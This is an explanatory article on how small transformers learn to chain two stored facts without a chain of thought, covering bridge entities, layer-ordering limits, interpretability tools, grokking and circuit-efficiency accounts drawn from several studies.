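# When transformers learn to chain two facts without writing out the middle step

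## Answering a two-hop question in one forward pass

A two-hop question depends on two facts, the first of which leads to the second. For example, answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires knowing who Russ's spouse is and where that person was born. Large language models do well on such questions when they write out the intermediate step. When they have to answer immediately, they often fail, even if they can state each fact correctly on its own.

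The gap also matters in practice. Two-hop questions are among the simplest that take more than one step of reasoning. If a model could not answer even these without writing out the middle step, it would probably have to write out its more complicated reasoning too, and people could then read it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) give this as their motive in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The Russ example comes from their data, for which they made up the people and the facts about them.

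### One question, two facts

An atomic fact is a single stored statement that links a subject, a relation and an object. "Russ's spouse is Hay" has the subject Russ, the relation "spouse" and the object Hay. "Hay was born in Showing" has the subject Hay, the relation "birthplace" and the object Showing, an invented city. Hay is the bridge entity: the object of one fact, the subject of the other, and a name that the question never mentions. The lookup that gets from Russ to Hay is the first hop, and the lookup that gets from Hay to Showing is the second hop. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, write the general rule as

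(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) imply (h, r₁, r₂, t),

where h is Russ, b is Hay, t is Showing, and r₁ and r₂ are the two relations.

With a chain of thought, a model first writes that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in Showing. Without one, it writes only "Showing", which it produces in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output). Latent composition means combining the two facts within that pass, without writing out the middle step.

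### The parts of a transformer that matter here

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state. Small experiments usually shorten the question to three tokens, "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace", which makes the computation easier to follow.

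Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention copies information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "spouse" can contain information about Russ but not about the later word "birthplace". The feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing state instead of overwriting it. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary against the state at the final position, and the highest-scoring token is the answer.

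Where do the facts sit? *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) made the case for the feed-forward layers. For an incoming state x, such a layer computes roughly

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ,

where each key kᵢ responds to a pattern in the input and each value vᵢ is what the layer adds when that pattern is present. A state that combines "Russ" and "spouse" would activate keys whose values add up to "Hay". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer this way, though only as one interpretation.

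Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They show that the embedding of "Russ" can itself hold all of Russ's facts, superimposed, while the feed-forward layer only selects the one that matches the relation. In small models, they froze the feed-forward layer and swapped in embeddings for new facts, and the model retrieved those facts without retraining. Both accounts still need a step that turns "Russ" and "spouse" into "Hay", and the key-value picture is easier to reason with.

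### Why the first lookup has to finish first

On the key-value picture, latent composition takes four steps:

1. Attention copies "Russ" to the position of "spouse", so that one hidden state holds both.
2. A feed-forward layer matches that combination and adds "Hay" to the state. The first hop is complete.
3. In a later layer, attention copies "Hay" to the position of "birthplace".
4. A feed-forward layer matches "Hay" with "birthplace" and adds "Showing".

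Information moves only upwards through the layers. Suppose the model stores Russ's marriage in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace in layer 10. By the time "Hay" appears, the computation has already passed the layer where Hay's birthplace is stored. If facts were spread evenly and at random over the layers, a pair would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues therefore make the rough prediction that bad ordering alone should leave accuracy near 50%, or higher if the model stores some facts in several places. Accuracy far below that needs a further explanation.

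A chain of thought removes the constraint. Once the model has written "Hay", that name is an input to the next forward pass, which starts from the bottom layer and can use facts stored in any layer. A looped transformer applies the same layers more than once in a forward pass, so it can also return to facts stored in earlier layers, without writing out the middle step.

Suppose an ordinary transformer has learned that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay's boss is Russ. To answer "Who is the boss of Russ's spouse?", it has to look up the marriage in an earlier layer than the job. For "Who is the spouse of Hay's boss?", the order is reversed. If the model stores each fact only once, it can chain them for only one of these questions, so to answer both this way it has to store at least one fact twice.

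*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) treats a two-hop question as a function applied twice. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, a system that could reuse its stored facts would compute f(f(Russ, spouse), birthplace). A transformer cannot apply f again within the same forward pass, so it may have to learn the same facts twice, as f₁ in lower layers and f₂ in higher ones. With N people and R relations, one copy of the facts takes about N·R·log₂N bits, or roughly 170,000 bits for 1,000 people and 17 relations. Two copies take 340,000 bits, and memorizing every two-hop answer separately takes N·R²·log₂N, or about 2.9 million.

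To see which of these a real model uses, they trained transformers of up to 15 million parameters and compared the information learned with an earlier estimate that transformers hold about 2 bits per parameter. Two copies fit the results best. The 2-bit estimate is not very firm, since their own runs on single facts gave closer to 1.6 bits per parameter, but the models' successes and failures on new questions also supported two copies.

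Even when the lookups happen in the right order, the model may fail to chain them. The first lookup has to leave "Hay" in a form that the second can use, and a model that has only learned to say "Hay" as an answer may not produce that form. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that this mismatch causes the two-hop curse, in which a model fine-tuned separately on A→B and B→C fails to answer A→C without a chain of thought.

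### Three ways to get the right answer

A correct answer does not show that the model did any of this. It may have composed the two facts, but it may instead have memorized that the question about Russ's spouse goes with "Showing". It may also have guessed, because "Showing" is a common birthplace in its training data or because names like Russ tend to go with certain cities. Memorizing and guessing are both shortcuts, since neither passes through Hay. Researchers use "memorizing circuit" for the internal computation that stores each two-hop answer separately, and "generalizing circuit" for the one that chains the two lookups.

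Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a subject's embedding, rather than the feed-forward layers, can store the memorized answers to every chain of relations that starts from that subject. However, the embedding's size has to grow in proportion to the number of chains, and 17 relations produce 289 two-relation chains.

The three routes are hard to tell apart with real-world questions. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have combined two facts about John Lennon, but its training data also contains a lot of text that mentions the song and Ono together. Nobody can search a large model's training data well enough to rule out that it learned the answer directly from such text.

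Invented facts solve most of this problem. Balesni and colleagues generated 693 chains like the one from Russ to Showing. For 450 of them, the training data contained both the atomic facts and the two-hop question, to encourage the model to learn composition. For the other 243, it contained only the atomic facts, in separate documents, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. No text gives the answers to those questions, so the model cannot have memorized them.

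To check whether the model was just guessing, the researchers also compared its loss (which is higher when the model gives an answer a lower probability) on the correct cities with its loss on the same cities shuffled among the questions. A model that has learned only which cities are common would have the same loss on both. If its loss is lower on the correct cities, it must be using what it learned about Russ and Hay.

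### Which facts has the model practised combining?

Unseen questions differ in difficulty, depending on what the model has done with the underlying facts. Four facts are enough to show how:

1. Russ's spouse is Hay.
2. Pim's boss is Hay.
3. Hay was born in Showing.
4. Hay works at Orrin.

These produce four two-hop questions. In both splits below, the model trains on all four atomic facts. The splits differ only in which two-hop questions it also trains on.

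| Question | Facts | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Russ's spouse born? | 1, 3 | Test: in-distribution | Training |
| Where does Russ's spouse work? | 1, 4 | Training | Test: out-of-distribution second hop |
| Where was Pim's boss born? | 2, 3 | Training | Test: out-of-distribution first hop |
| Where does Pim's boss work? | 2, 4 | Training | Test: out-of-distribution in both hops |

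The test question in split A is in-distribution because, although it was not in the training data, each of its facts was used in other two-hop questions that were. The test questions in split B are out-of-distribution because each needs at least one fact that appeared in training only on its own. A person who understood the rule would find all of these questions equally easy, while a memorizing circuit would fail on all of them. A model with separate stores for the two hops should answer the split A question correctly, but in split B nothing in training would have led it to put fact 4 in its second store.

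A model's ability to generalize depends partly on which hop uses the unpractised fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models generalize reliably when the second hop follows the training distribution and always fail when it does not. Wang and colleagues' out-of-distribution questions use unpractised facts in both hops, whereas Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, test each hop separately.

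The splits also differ in their inferred-to-atomic ratio φ, the number of two-hop training examples divided by the number of atomic facts they are built from. φ is 3/4 in split A and 1/2 in split B. Real experiments use far more data. A typical dataset from Wang and colleagues has 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and a φ of 7.2.

### Looking for Hay inside the model

Test scores show whether a model generalizes. To find out how it generalizes, researchers use three main tools to look for the bridge entity in the hidden states.

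The logit lens scores a hidden state from the middle of the network against every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the final state. If "Hay" ranks near the top for the state at "spouse", the state encodes Hay in roughly the form that the model uses for output. This does not show that later layers use it. Ye and colleagues could read the bridge entity from the relevant state in 92.1% of cases when their model had memorized its training questions but could answer almost no new ones. This happened because the state at "spouse" cannot depend on later tokens, so it is identical in the two-hop question and in the plain question "Who is Russ's spouse?", which the model had also learned to answer. A negative result is also weak evidence, since the state may encode Hay in a form that the output scores do not pick up.

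A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict the bridge entity from hidden states. Because it can learn the model's internal format, it can find information that the logit lens misses. When Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first and a last name, for example, a probe recovered the bridge entity's last name from the state at the first relation. But a probe only detects a correlation, and it can miss differences between models. Johnston and colleagues found the bridge entity no easier to recover from models that composed than from models that memorized, although the two groups behaved quite differently on new questions.

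Activation patching changes a hidden state instead of reading it. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these tools to non-experts, makes the same distinction. Suppose Tove's spouse is Lod, who was born in Merrin. The experimenter runs the model on Tove's question and saves the hidden state at "spouse", then runs the model on Russ's question with the saved state swapped in at the same layer and position. If the answer changes from "Showing" to "Merrin", that state affects the answer. Repeating this for many questions, layers and positions maps where the information travels.

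Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of the swap matters. Putting Tove's state into Russ's run tests whether the original state was necessary for "Showing". Putting Russ's state into Tove's run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Showing". The two tests can give different results. If the other run asks where Tove's spouse works, restoring Hay alone gives Hay's employer, and "Showing" appears only if the experimenter also restores the second relation. Conversely, a model that has both composed and memorized an answer may still output "Showing" after the swap, because the memorized route still works. The results hold only for the kinds of prompts the experimenter chose.

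Ordinary patching also doesn't show whether the state encodes Hay or just "Russ" and "spouse" side by side. Ye and colleagues therefore move the state into a question with different relations, such as "Where does Tove's boss work?" If the model then names Hay's employer, the later layers are using the state as a representation of Hay. That result is much better evidence of composition than reading "Hay" off with the logit lens.

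### Grokking

These tools are especially useful during training, because a network can change how it solves a problem long after its training score has stopped improving. Grokking is generalization to unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported it in small transformers that learned tables of arithmetic operations. In their best-known run, the network trained on half of all divisions modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps, but barely generalized before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. They chose that run's settings to emphasize how late generalization can begin. With more training data, accuracy on the training examples and on the unseen ones tended to rise together. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the network's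 parameters towards zero, greatly reduced the amount of data needed to generalize.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and in models other than transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced it on images, language and molecules in *Omnigrok* (2022), and Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in models as simple as linear regression in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023). Wang and colleagues found it in small transformers learning to answer two-hop questions.

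## Delayed composition in small transformers

A small transformer that groks two-hop questions first fits its training set (it gets more than 99% of the atomic facts and two-hop training examples right) and only later answers unseen in-distribution questions almost perfectly. Researchers measure this delay in steps, each a parameter update on one batch of examples, or in passes through the training data.

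This definition excludes out-of-distribution questions because an ordinary transformer may never learn to answer them, which is a different problem from learning to answer them late.

### The main experiment

Wang and colleagues generated a random knowledge graph, a network in which points are entities and labelled arrows are facts, with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity was the subject of 20 facts, each with a different relation and a randomly chosen object, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Because the graph is random, guessing rarely works. Each relation occurs in about 200 facts, so a model that used only the second relation to guess one of its objects would be right about once in 200 tries.

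A random 95% of the facts, 38,000 in all, could appear in two-hop training examples, while the other 2,000 appeared only on their own. The model trained on all 40,000 atomic facts and on a random sample of the two-hop questions that the 38,000 facts allow. In the main run φ was 7.2, which gives 273,600 two-hop examples, or around 38% of the possible questions. φ could not have gone much above 19, because each of the 38,000 facts leads to an entity with about 19 facts from the same group.

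The model was a standard GPT-2-style transformer with 8 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 768-dimensional hidden states. It started from random parameters and trained on batches of 512 examples, with a weight decay of 0.1.

The model fitted the training set after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its best score on unseen in-distribution questions was 9.2%, well above guessing but far below its training score of over 99%, so some generalization had already begun. Wang and colleagues kept training, and the score on unseen questions rose until it was nearly perfect, after about 50 times as many steps as fitting the training set had taken. On out-of-distribution questions, the score stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

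The model could recite all the training examples after 14,000 steps, but it took fifty times as long, 700,000 steps, to reliably combine facts in new ways. One pass through the data takes a little over 600 steps, so the model had seen each example about 23 times at the first point and more than 1,100 times at the second.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the experiment with a dataset of the same size and the same φ. Its model was still memorizing at step 3,000 and was generalizing to unseen in-distribution questions by step 100,000. This took far fewer steps than in the original, but each step used eight times as many examples, with 1,024 on each of four processors. The two points fall at about 39 and 1,300 passes through the data, which is close to the original result. The comparison is rough because these are the points at which the researchers inspected the model, not the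 exact start and end of the delay.

### What makes the delay longer or shorter

The inferred-to-atomic ratio φ has the largest reported effect. When Wang and colleagues kept the graph the same and added two-hop examples, the model generalized sooner. At φ = 18, it answered 96.7% of unseen in-distribution questions correctly before it finished fitting the training set, so there was no delay. Fitting took somewhat longer at high ratios, but every run finished within 25,000 steps. At φ = 18, the model trains on about 95% of all possible questions, which leaves few to test it on. Because the graph is random, there is still no obvious way to answer those correctly without the bridge entity.

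*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) reports an effect in the same direction at much lower ratios of two-hop sentences to atomic facts. Doubling the ratio from two to four raised its baseline models' accuracy on in-distribution questions but not on out-of-distribution ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that, at φ = 9, the model generalized sooner with stronger weight decay and later with weaker weight decay. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes later work in which smaller initial parameters helped too.

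Larger models needed fewer steps. Wang and colleagues tested this at φ = 5.4, 9 and 18, and the overall pattern of generalization was the same at every model size.

In most of these experiments each entity is one token, but Wang and colleagues also ran some in which each entity had a first and last name, both drawn from pools that many entities shared. The model generalized later with these longer names, and later still when more entities shared each name, but it always generalized eventually. One likely reason for the delay is that sharing names shrinks the vocabulary, which makes the model slightly smaller. Another is that the first hop has to produce both halves of the bridge entity's name.

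### More data, or a different mix?

Earlier accounts attributed grokking mainly to the amount of training data. They proposed a critical data size above which a network generalizes instead of memorizing, and does so faster as the data grows. This fits what Power and colleagues saw in arithmetic. But a table of divisions modulo 97 has a fixed number of entries, so adding training examples also increases the share of the table that the network sees. The arithmetic experiments therefore cannot show whether the amount of data or the share matters.

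Two-hop questions can separate the effect of data size from that of data distribution, because the graph can grow while φ, the ratio of two-hop examples to atomic facts, stays fixed. Wang and colleagues held φ at 9 and varied the number of entities. The gap between the training and test accuracy curves, plotted against passes through the data, stayed about the same. Raising φ on the same graph narrowed the gap. They concluded that grokking depends on a critical data distribution and not on a critical data size.

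This holds for passes through the data, not for training steps. With twice the data, a pass takes twice as many steps, so the model still needs about twice as much computation to generalize. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports an apparent counterexample, in which a model generalized much sooner on a graph with 200 entities and 20 relations than on the full graph with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Venuto and Venuto attribute this to density, since every entity in the small graph has all 20 relations, while an entity in the full graph has only 20 of the 200. However, they trained both models for the same number of steps, so the model with a tenth of the facts went through its data far more often, which could explain much of the difference. They also added reformatted copies of the atomic facts to help with out-of-distribution questions, so their runs do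 not test the original set-up directly.

A more serious limitation is that every entity in Wang and colleagues' graphs has 20 facts, so a φ of 9 always means that the model sees just under half of the possible two-hop questions. The delay might depend on the number of two-hop examples per fact or on the share of possible questions the model has seen. Telling these apart would require varying the number of facts per entity while keeping φ fixed.

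How the two-hop examples are spread over the facts may also matter. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on the same kind of graph. It eventually learned to combine even the 2,000 facts that never appear in two-hop training examples, but took about a million steps to do so reliably. They then added two-hop examples in which these facts served as first hops and as second hops, always paired with ordinary facts. The model then learned to combine the 2,000 facts with each other within 300,000 steps. So how often each fact is used in each position may be what matters, and φ may be a rough average of that.

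### Why would a model stop memorizing?

After 14,000 steps, the model gets nearly every training example right, so it is not obvious why further training should change how it answers them.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

The prediction loss falls as the model gives the right answers higher probabilities. The other term is weight decay, where ‖θ‖ measures the overall size of the parameters and α sets the penalty's strength. A model that already gets every answer right can still lower its prediction loss by raising the scores of those answers. This usually takes larger parameters, which increase the penalty. Training settles where the two effects balance. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small parameters.

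Their explanation has three premises:

1. Both a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can fit the training data, but only the generalizing circuit works on unseen examples.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. Training builds the memorizing circuit faster.

If all three are true, the memorizing circuit forms first and fits the training set. Training can then lower the total loss further by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one. This shift raises accuracy on unseen examples.

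To check that these three conditions are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated two lookup tables whose strengths changed during training. With all three conditions in place, the simulation showed grokking. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, performance on unseen examples never improved. When both tables were equally quick to learn, performance on unseen examples improved together with training performance.

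A memorizing circuit should become less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example and needs larger parameters to keep its predictions equally confident. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so it does not have to change. Above some critical training set size, the generalizing circuit should therefore become the more efficient of the two.

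Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, giving some of them random answers so that they could only memorize. The memorizing networks needed larger parameters to reach the same scores as the dataset grew, while networks that had generalized did not.

They also predicted an effect that nobody had reported, in which a network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. This happened, and accuracy on unseen examples fell from very high to almost zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. As they had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay did not change the dataset size at which accuracy dropped. The result is good evidence for the theory, because it is hard to explain if networks simply find better solutions the longer they train.

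### Counting what each circuit has to store

Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two-hop questions, but they compare the number of facts each circuit has to store rather than its efficiency.

Let A be the number of atomic facts that can appear in two-hop training examples, which is 38,000 in the main experiment. The memorizing circuit stores each of these facts, plus a separate answer for each of the φA two-hop examples, for a total of A(1 + φ) items. The generalizing circuit stores the facts twice, once for each hop. The second copy only needs the facts that occur as second hops in training, so the total is at most 2A items, regardless of the number of two-hop examples.

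| φ | Two-hop examples | Items in the memorizing circuit | Items in the generalizing circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 311,600 | at most 76,000 | at least 4.1 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 722,000 | at most 76,000 | at least 9.5 |

Both circuits also need one copy of the 2,000 remaining facts, which hardly affects the comparison.

The ratio is at least (1 + φ)/2. This lower bound increases with φ, which fits the finding that models generalize sooner at higher ratios. The bound does not depend on A, consistent with the finding that a larger graph with the same φ makes no difference. If the amount of data were what mattered, the larger graph should have helped.

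### Is the number of facts a fair measure?

The number of stored items is a reasonable measure of information. Each item identifies one of 2,000 entities, which takes about 11 bits, so at φ = 7.2 the memorizing circuit holds about 3.4 million bits and the generalizing circuit at most 0.8 million. These would take up about 1.7 million and 0.4 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, the estimate Johnston and colleagues used. The layers of an 8-layer model of this width have about 57 million parameters, so either circuit fits easily, and a shortage of space cannot be what makes the model switch. Something in training has to favour the smaller circuit.

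Varma and colleagues define efficiency by the size of the parameters, so the number of stored facts is only a rough measure of it. Composing an answer takes two lookups with a copying step in between, which could require larger parameters than one direct lookup, even if the circuit stores fewer facts. Wang and colleagues argue that these extra parts become negligible as the number of facts grows. That is plausible, but the direct test would measure the size of the parameters each circuit needs, as Varma and colleagues did for addition.

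Another problem with the count is that it leaves no room for a threshold. The generalizing circuit needs a second copy only of the facts used as second hops in training, and these cannot outnumber the two-hop examples. At any φ, then, it stores no more items than the memorizing circuit. Taken literally, this means that a model should eventually generalize even at a very low φ, and that a model that has generalized should never go back to memorizing if training continues at a lower φ. Networks trained on addition modulo 113 did go back. Either the parts left out of the count become important at low ratios, or two-hop composition has no true threshold and models at low ratios just need longer training than researchers are willing to run. Wang and colleagues' results show how speed varies with φ but do not establish a cut-off.

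### Does efficiency explain the delay?

The effect of φ does not by itself show that efficiency is the cause. A higher φ also slows the memorizing circuit by giving it more answers to store, and it provides more training for the generalizing circuit, since each atomic fact serves as the second hop in φ training examples on average. Both changes affect how quickly the circuits form (the third premise), and either could shorten the delay even if efficiency played no role.

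That premise is also the least understood. Varma and colleagues explicitly leave open the question of why generalizing circuits develop more slowly. Their theory gives a reason why the model eventually composes facts, but it does not predict that this would take 50 times as long as fitting the training set.

If weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, drives the switch, then a stronger penalty should speed it up, and for two-hop questions it does. But networks can also grok without any weight decay, although this takes longer and is often much harder to bring about. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the method that updates the parameters, has its own tendency towards efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to it. Wang and colleagues also use both in their explanation. This would explain why the delay grows as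 weight decay gets weaker, without becoming infinite. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because an experimenter who sets weight decay to zero still can't remove the tendency that comes from gradient descent.

A late rise in accuracy also does not prove that a generalizing circuit has taken over. In another experiment, He and colleagues added two-hop examples that used the 2,000 set-aside facts only as second hops. Accuracy on test questions about these facts rose late, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not find the bridge entity in the middle layers. That negative result is weak evidence on its own, but when the researchers then taught the model new facts, it memorized them and could not combine them with old ones. Models in which the bridge entity did appear could combine them when the new fact was the first hop. He and colleagues call the first model's behavior "fake"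 grokking, and they found it only in looped transformers.

### Delayed composition with real-world facts

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to produce grokking with encyclopedic facts instead of a random graph. They used 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia that each combine several facts. They put its φ at about 0.5, far below the ratios in the random-graph experiments. Their model was an 8-layer transformer of the same design, also trained from scratch.

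They first trained the model on the original data for comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country. It reached 100% accuracy on the training examples but showed no late improvement on new ones. They then used a language model to generate more facts and questions, which raised φ to 8, and accuracy on out-of-distribution comparison questions reached 96%. The headline result of 95–100% comes from these comparison questions, which do not require chaining two facts. The model can look up both places' countries at the same time because neither lookup depends on the other.

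The results were quite different for composition questions, such as who directed the sequel to a certain film. Abramov and colleagues expanded 200 atomic facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, a φ of 6.25. In the best of three runs, accuracy was 93% on in-distribution questions and 7% on out-of-distribution ones, and out-of-distribution accuracy did not rise late in training. Even the 93% is hard to interpret, because they define in-distribution questions as new combinations of practised facts, which would make the score a sign of composition, but then attribute it to memorization of familiar patterns.

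The study also does not isolate the effect of φ, because the amount of comparison data rose along with the ratio, from 60 questions to 8,000. "Real-world" applies only loosely to the composition data, since at least 4,900 of the 5,000 questions were new and the method is designed to allow false generated facts. The study shows that a model can learn from questions in the style of a real benchmark once there are enough of them, but not that delayed composition happens with natural text.

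The figure of 0.5 largely reflects how the benchmark pairs questions with facts, since two supporting facts for one question give a ratio of one half. It is therefore not a good estimate of φ for natural text. Abramov and colleagues also offer a more general argument. If each entity is the subject of b facts on average and the objects are random, each fact leads to an entity with about b further facts. There are then about b possible two-hop questions per atomic fact, so φ cannot be much higher than b. In Wang and colleagues' graph, b is 20. Real collections of facts tend to be sparse, which would keep φ low even if a text spelled out every possible combination.

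This limit assumes randomness. In a real collection, a country is the object of many facts and the subject of many others, so it creates far more chains than an average entity. But the limit only concerns how many two-hop questions the facts allow. A model learns from how often text states the combined fact, for example that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, and none of these results measures that.

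*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports a more encouraging result on natural-language questions built from Wikidata5M, a large collection of real-world facts. Two models correctly answered at least 99% of unseen in-distribution questions. Both were looped transformers, so this does not show how long an ordinary transformer would take to learn to chain facts.

Natural text probably does not have a single φ. Abramov and colleagues define the ratio separately for each relation, and argue that a model could learn to compose common relations while still memorizing answers about rare ones. Pan and colleagues describe a similar finding from a study of large-scale pretraining, where the shift from memorization to generalization happened at different times for different kinds of data. Average performance across all the data could rise smoothly even if generalization on each kind came after a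 long delay.

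## The parts of a two-hop circuit and the order in which they form

Researchers first work out which parts of the finished model chain two facts, and how. They then look for the same parts in checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to find out what changes when the model starts to answer unseen two-hop questions.

A generalizing circuit needs three parts to answer "Where was Russ's spouse born?" The first looks up Russ's spouse in the lower layers, and the second looks up the spouse's birthplace in the upper layers. The third carries "birthplace" up through the lower layers so that the second lookup can use it.

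The route for "birthplace" has to bring in the relation only once Hay is available. Suppose the model has also learned where Russ was born. When a question asks for Russ's birthplace, the lower layers can match "Russ" with "birthplace" straight away. If they did the same in the two-hop question, the model would name Russ's birthplace instead of Hay's.

### One question, layer by layer

Wang and colleagues found these parts in an 8-layer transformer trained at φ = 9. In their numbering, layer 0 is the input embeddings and layer 8 is the state that gives the answer. The first hop ends at layer 5 and the second begins there. For the tokens "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace", the computation runs like this:

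1. At layer 0, the state at each position contains only its own token.
2. Between layers 0 and 5, the state at "spouse" takes in "Russ" and the model retrieves the first fact. By layer 5, the logit lens reads this state as "Hay".
3. Over the same layers, the state at "birthplace" goes on encoding "birthplace".
4. Between layers 5 and 8, the model combines Hay with "birthplace" at the last position and retrieves the second fact. The state at layer 8 reads as "Showing".

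The evidence comes from the logit lens and activation patching. To patch the state at "spouse", the researchers replaced it with the state at the same position from a run where they had changed the relation to one that led to a different answer, such as "boss". For the other positions, they changed the word at that position instead. A state's causal strength is the share of 300 questions on which patching it changed the answer.

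They then took the nine states, from three positions at each of layers 0, 5 and 8, and removed those with little or no effect on the answer. The layer-8 states at "Russ" and "spouse" cannot affect the answer, because no later layer can carry information from them to the last position. The layer-5 state at "Russ" had little effect. That leaves six states: the three inputs, the layer-5 states at "spouse" and "birthplace", and the output.

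Replacing "Russ" or "spouse" in the input also did not affect the layer-5 state at "birthplace". So in the finished circuit, information about Russ's spouse has to reach the answer through the layer-5 state at "spouse". This is only approximately true, because the test detects a change only when the top-ranked token changes.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested that connection more directly, in a model of the same size. Blocking attention from "birthplace" to "spouse" in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero, while blocking it in the lower layers had almost no effect. For single facts, by contrast, the model needed to attend to the subject in the lower layers but hardly at all in layers 6 to 8. This fits a circuit that finds Hay in the lower layers and fetches it for the second lookup in the upper layers.

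Venuto and Venuto used this circuit structure to design training data that let a model use facts as the second hop even when those facts had never appeared in two-hop examples.

The boundary at layer 5 is specific to these small models. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in pretrained language models, the final answer often becomes readable at the last position in the same layer where the bridge entity becomes readable at the subject, or in an earlier one. Large models may therefore not follow such a clear sequence, although the layer where an entity becomes readable isn't necessarily the layer where the model uses it.

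### What changes once the training data is fitted

Wang and colleagues repeated these measurements at checkpoints from when the model had fitted its training data until it had grokked. All 300 questions came from the training set, so the model answered them correctly throughout. Any change in causal strength therefore reflected a change in how the model reached the same answers.

At the first of these checkpoints, the logit lens could already read the bridge entity, Hay, from the layer-5 state at the first relation. But replacing that state rarely changed the answer, so the model mostly produced "Showing" without using it. As training continued, replacing the state changed the answer increasingly often.

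One would expect this if the model starts by memorizing. It could gather "Russ", "spouse" and "birthplace" at the last position in the lower layers and retrieve the stored answer directly. Replacing the state at "spouse" in layer 5 would then come too late to affect the answer. Once the model depends on the second lookup, the same replacement removes information the model needs.

The other change during grokking was at the second relation, where the layer-5 state came to encode "birthplace" more clearly. The researchers measured this by taking 1 divided by the token's rank in the logit lens and averaging over questions, so a token that always ranks first scores 1 and one that always ranks second scores 0.5.

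Wang and colleagues interpret both changes as signs that the second hop is forming in the upper layers. But if the memorizing circuit adds information about the answer at the last position, "birthplace" could become easier to read simply because that circuit is weakening, even if the model isn't getting better at keeping the relation until the upper layers. The growing causal effect of Hay is better evidence that the model is building a second lookup.

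The causal strengths changed smoothly and in one direction, but they are averages over 300 questions. The model could have switched abruptly on each question at a different time and still produced a smooth curve. This is plausible because the second lookup has to store many separate facts. Ye and colleagues found that a model learned to use a fact as the second hop earlier if the fact had appeared more often in that role during training.

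The change can be sharper when the model doesn't have to store the facts. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) describes a three-layer transformer that received the facts in its prompt, along with distracting ones. Early in training it guessed uniformly, then abruptly switched to looking up the two facts in sequence. It had to learn how to find facts in the prompt, but didn't have to fill a second store with thousands of them.

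### Why Hay is readable so early

The bridge entity is readable early partly because small models usually train on atomic facts alongside two-hop questions. The state at "spouse" is the same in both, so a model that has learned the atomic fact must represent Hay at this position by the last layer, even if it has never composed two facts. How many layers earlier Hay appears is an open question.

Wang and colleagues' runs with entities that had first and last names support this explanation. To learn an atomic fact, the model only needed to predict the first name from its state at the relation, because it could produce the last name at the next position. But as grokking went on, the probe recovered the last name from that state with increasing accuracy, so learning to compose added information to the state that the atomic facts had not required.

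Ye and colleagues went further and removed all the atomic facts from the training data, leaving only two-hop questions. For example, the data included where Russ's spouse was born and works, but not that Russ's spouse is Hay. The model still learned to answer unseen in-distribution questions, so atomic facts are not necessary for composition. A second model that also trained on the atomic facts behind those questions learned much sooner.

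The first model is never told who Russ's spouse is, but it can learn from the two-hop questions that Russ's spouse and Pim's boss have the same birthplace, the same employer and so on. It can then give the two descriptions a shared internal representation, without needing to know that this person is called Hay, and use it to answer a question it has only seen about one of them.

Ye and colleagues suggest that atomic facts help because they restrict the states at the first relation to ones from which the model can read off the right entity, so it has fewer possibilities to search when it learns to compose. To test this, they removed only some of the atomic facts and kept the two-hop questions that depended on them. The model learned to state the missing facts when asked at the same time as it learned to answer unseen two-hop questions. For example, if it had seen "Pim's boss is Hay" and had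 learned to represent Russ's spouse the same way as Pim's boss, it could also name Hay as Russ's spouse.

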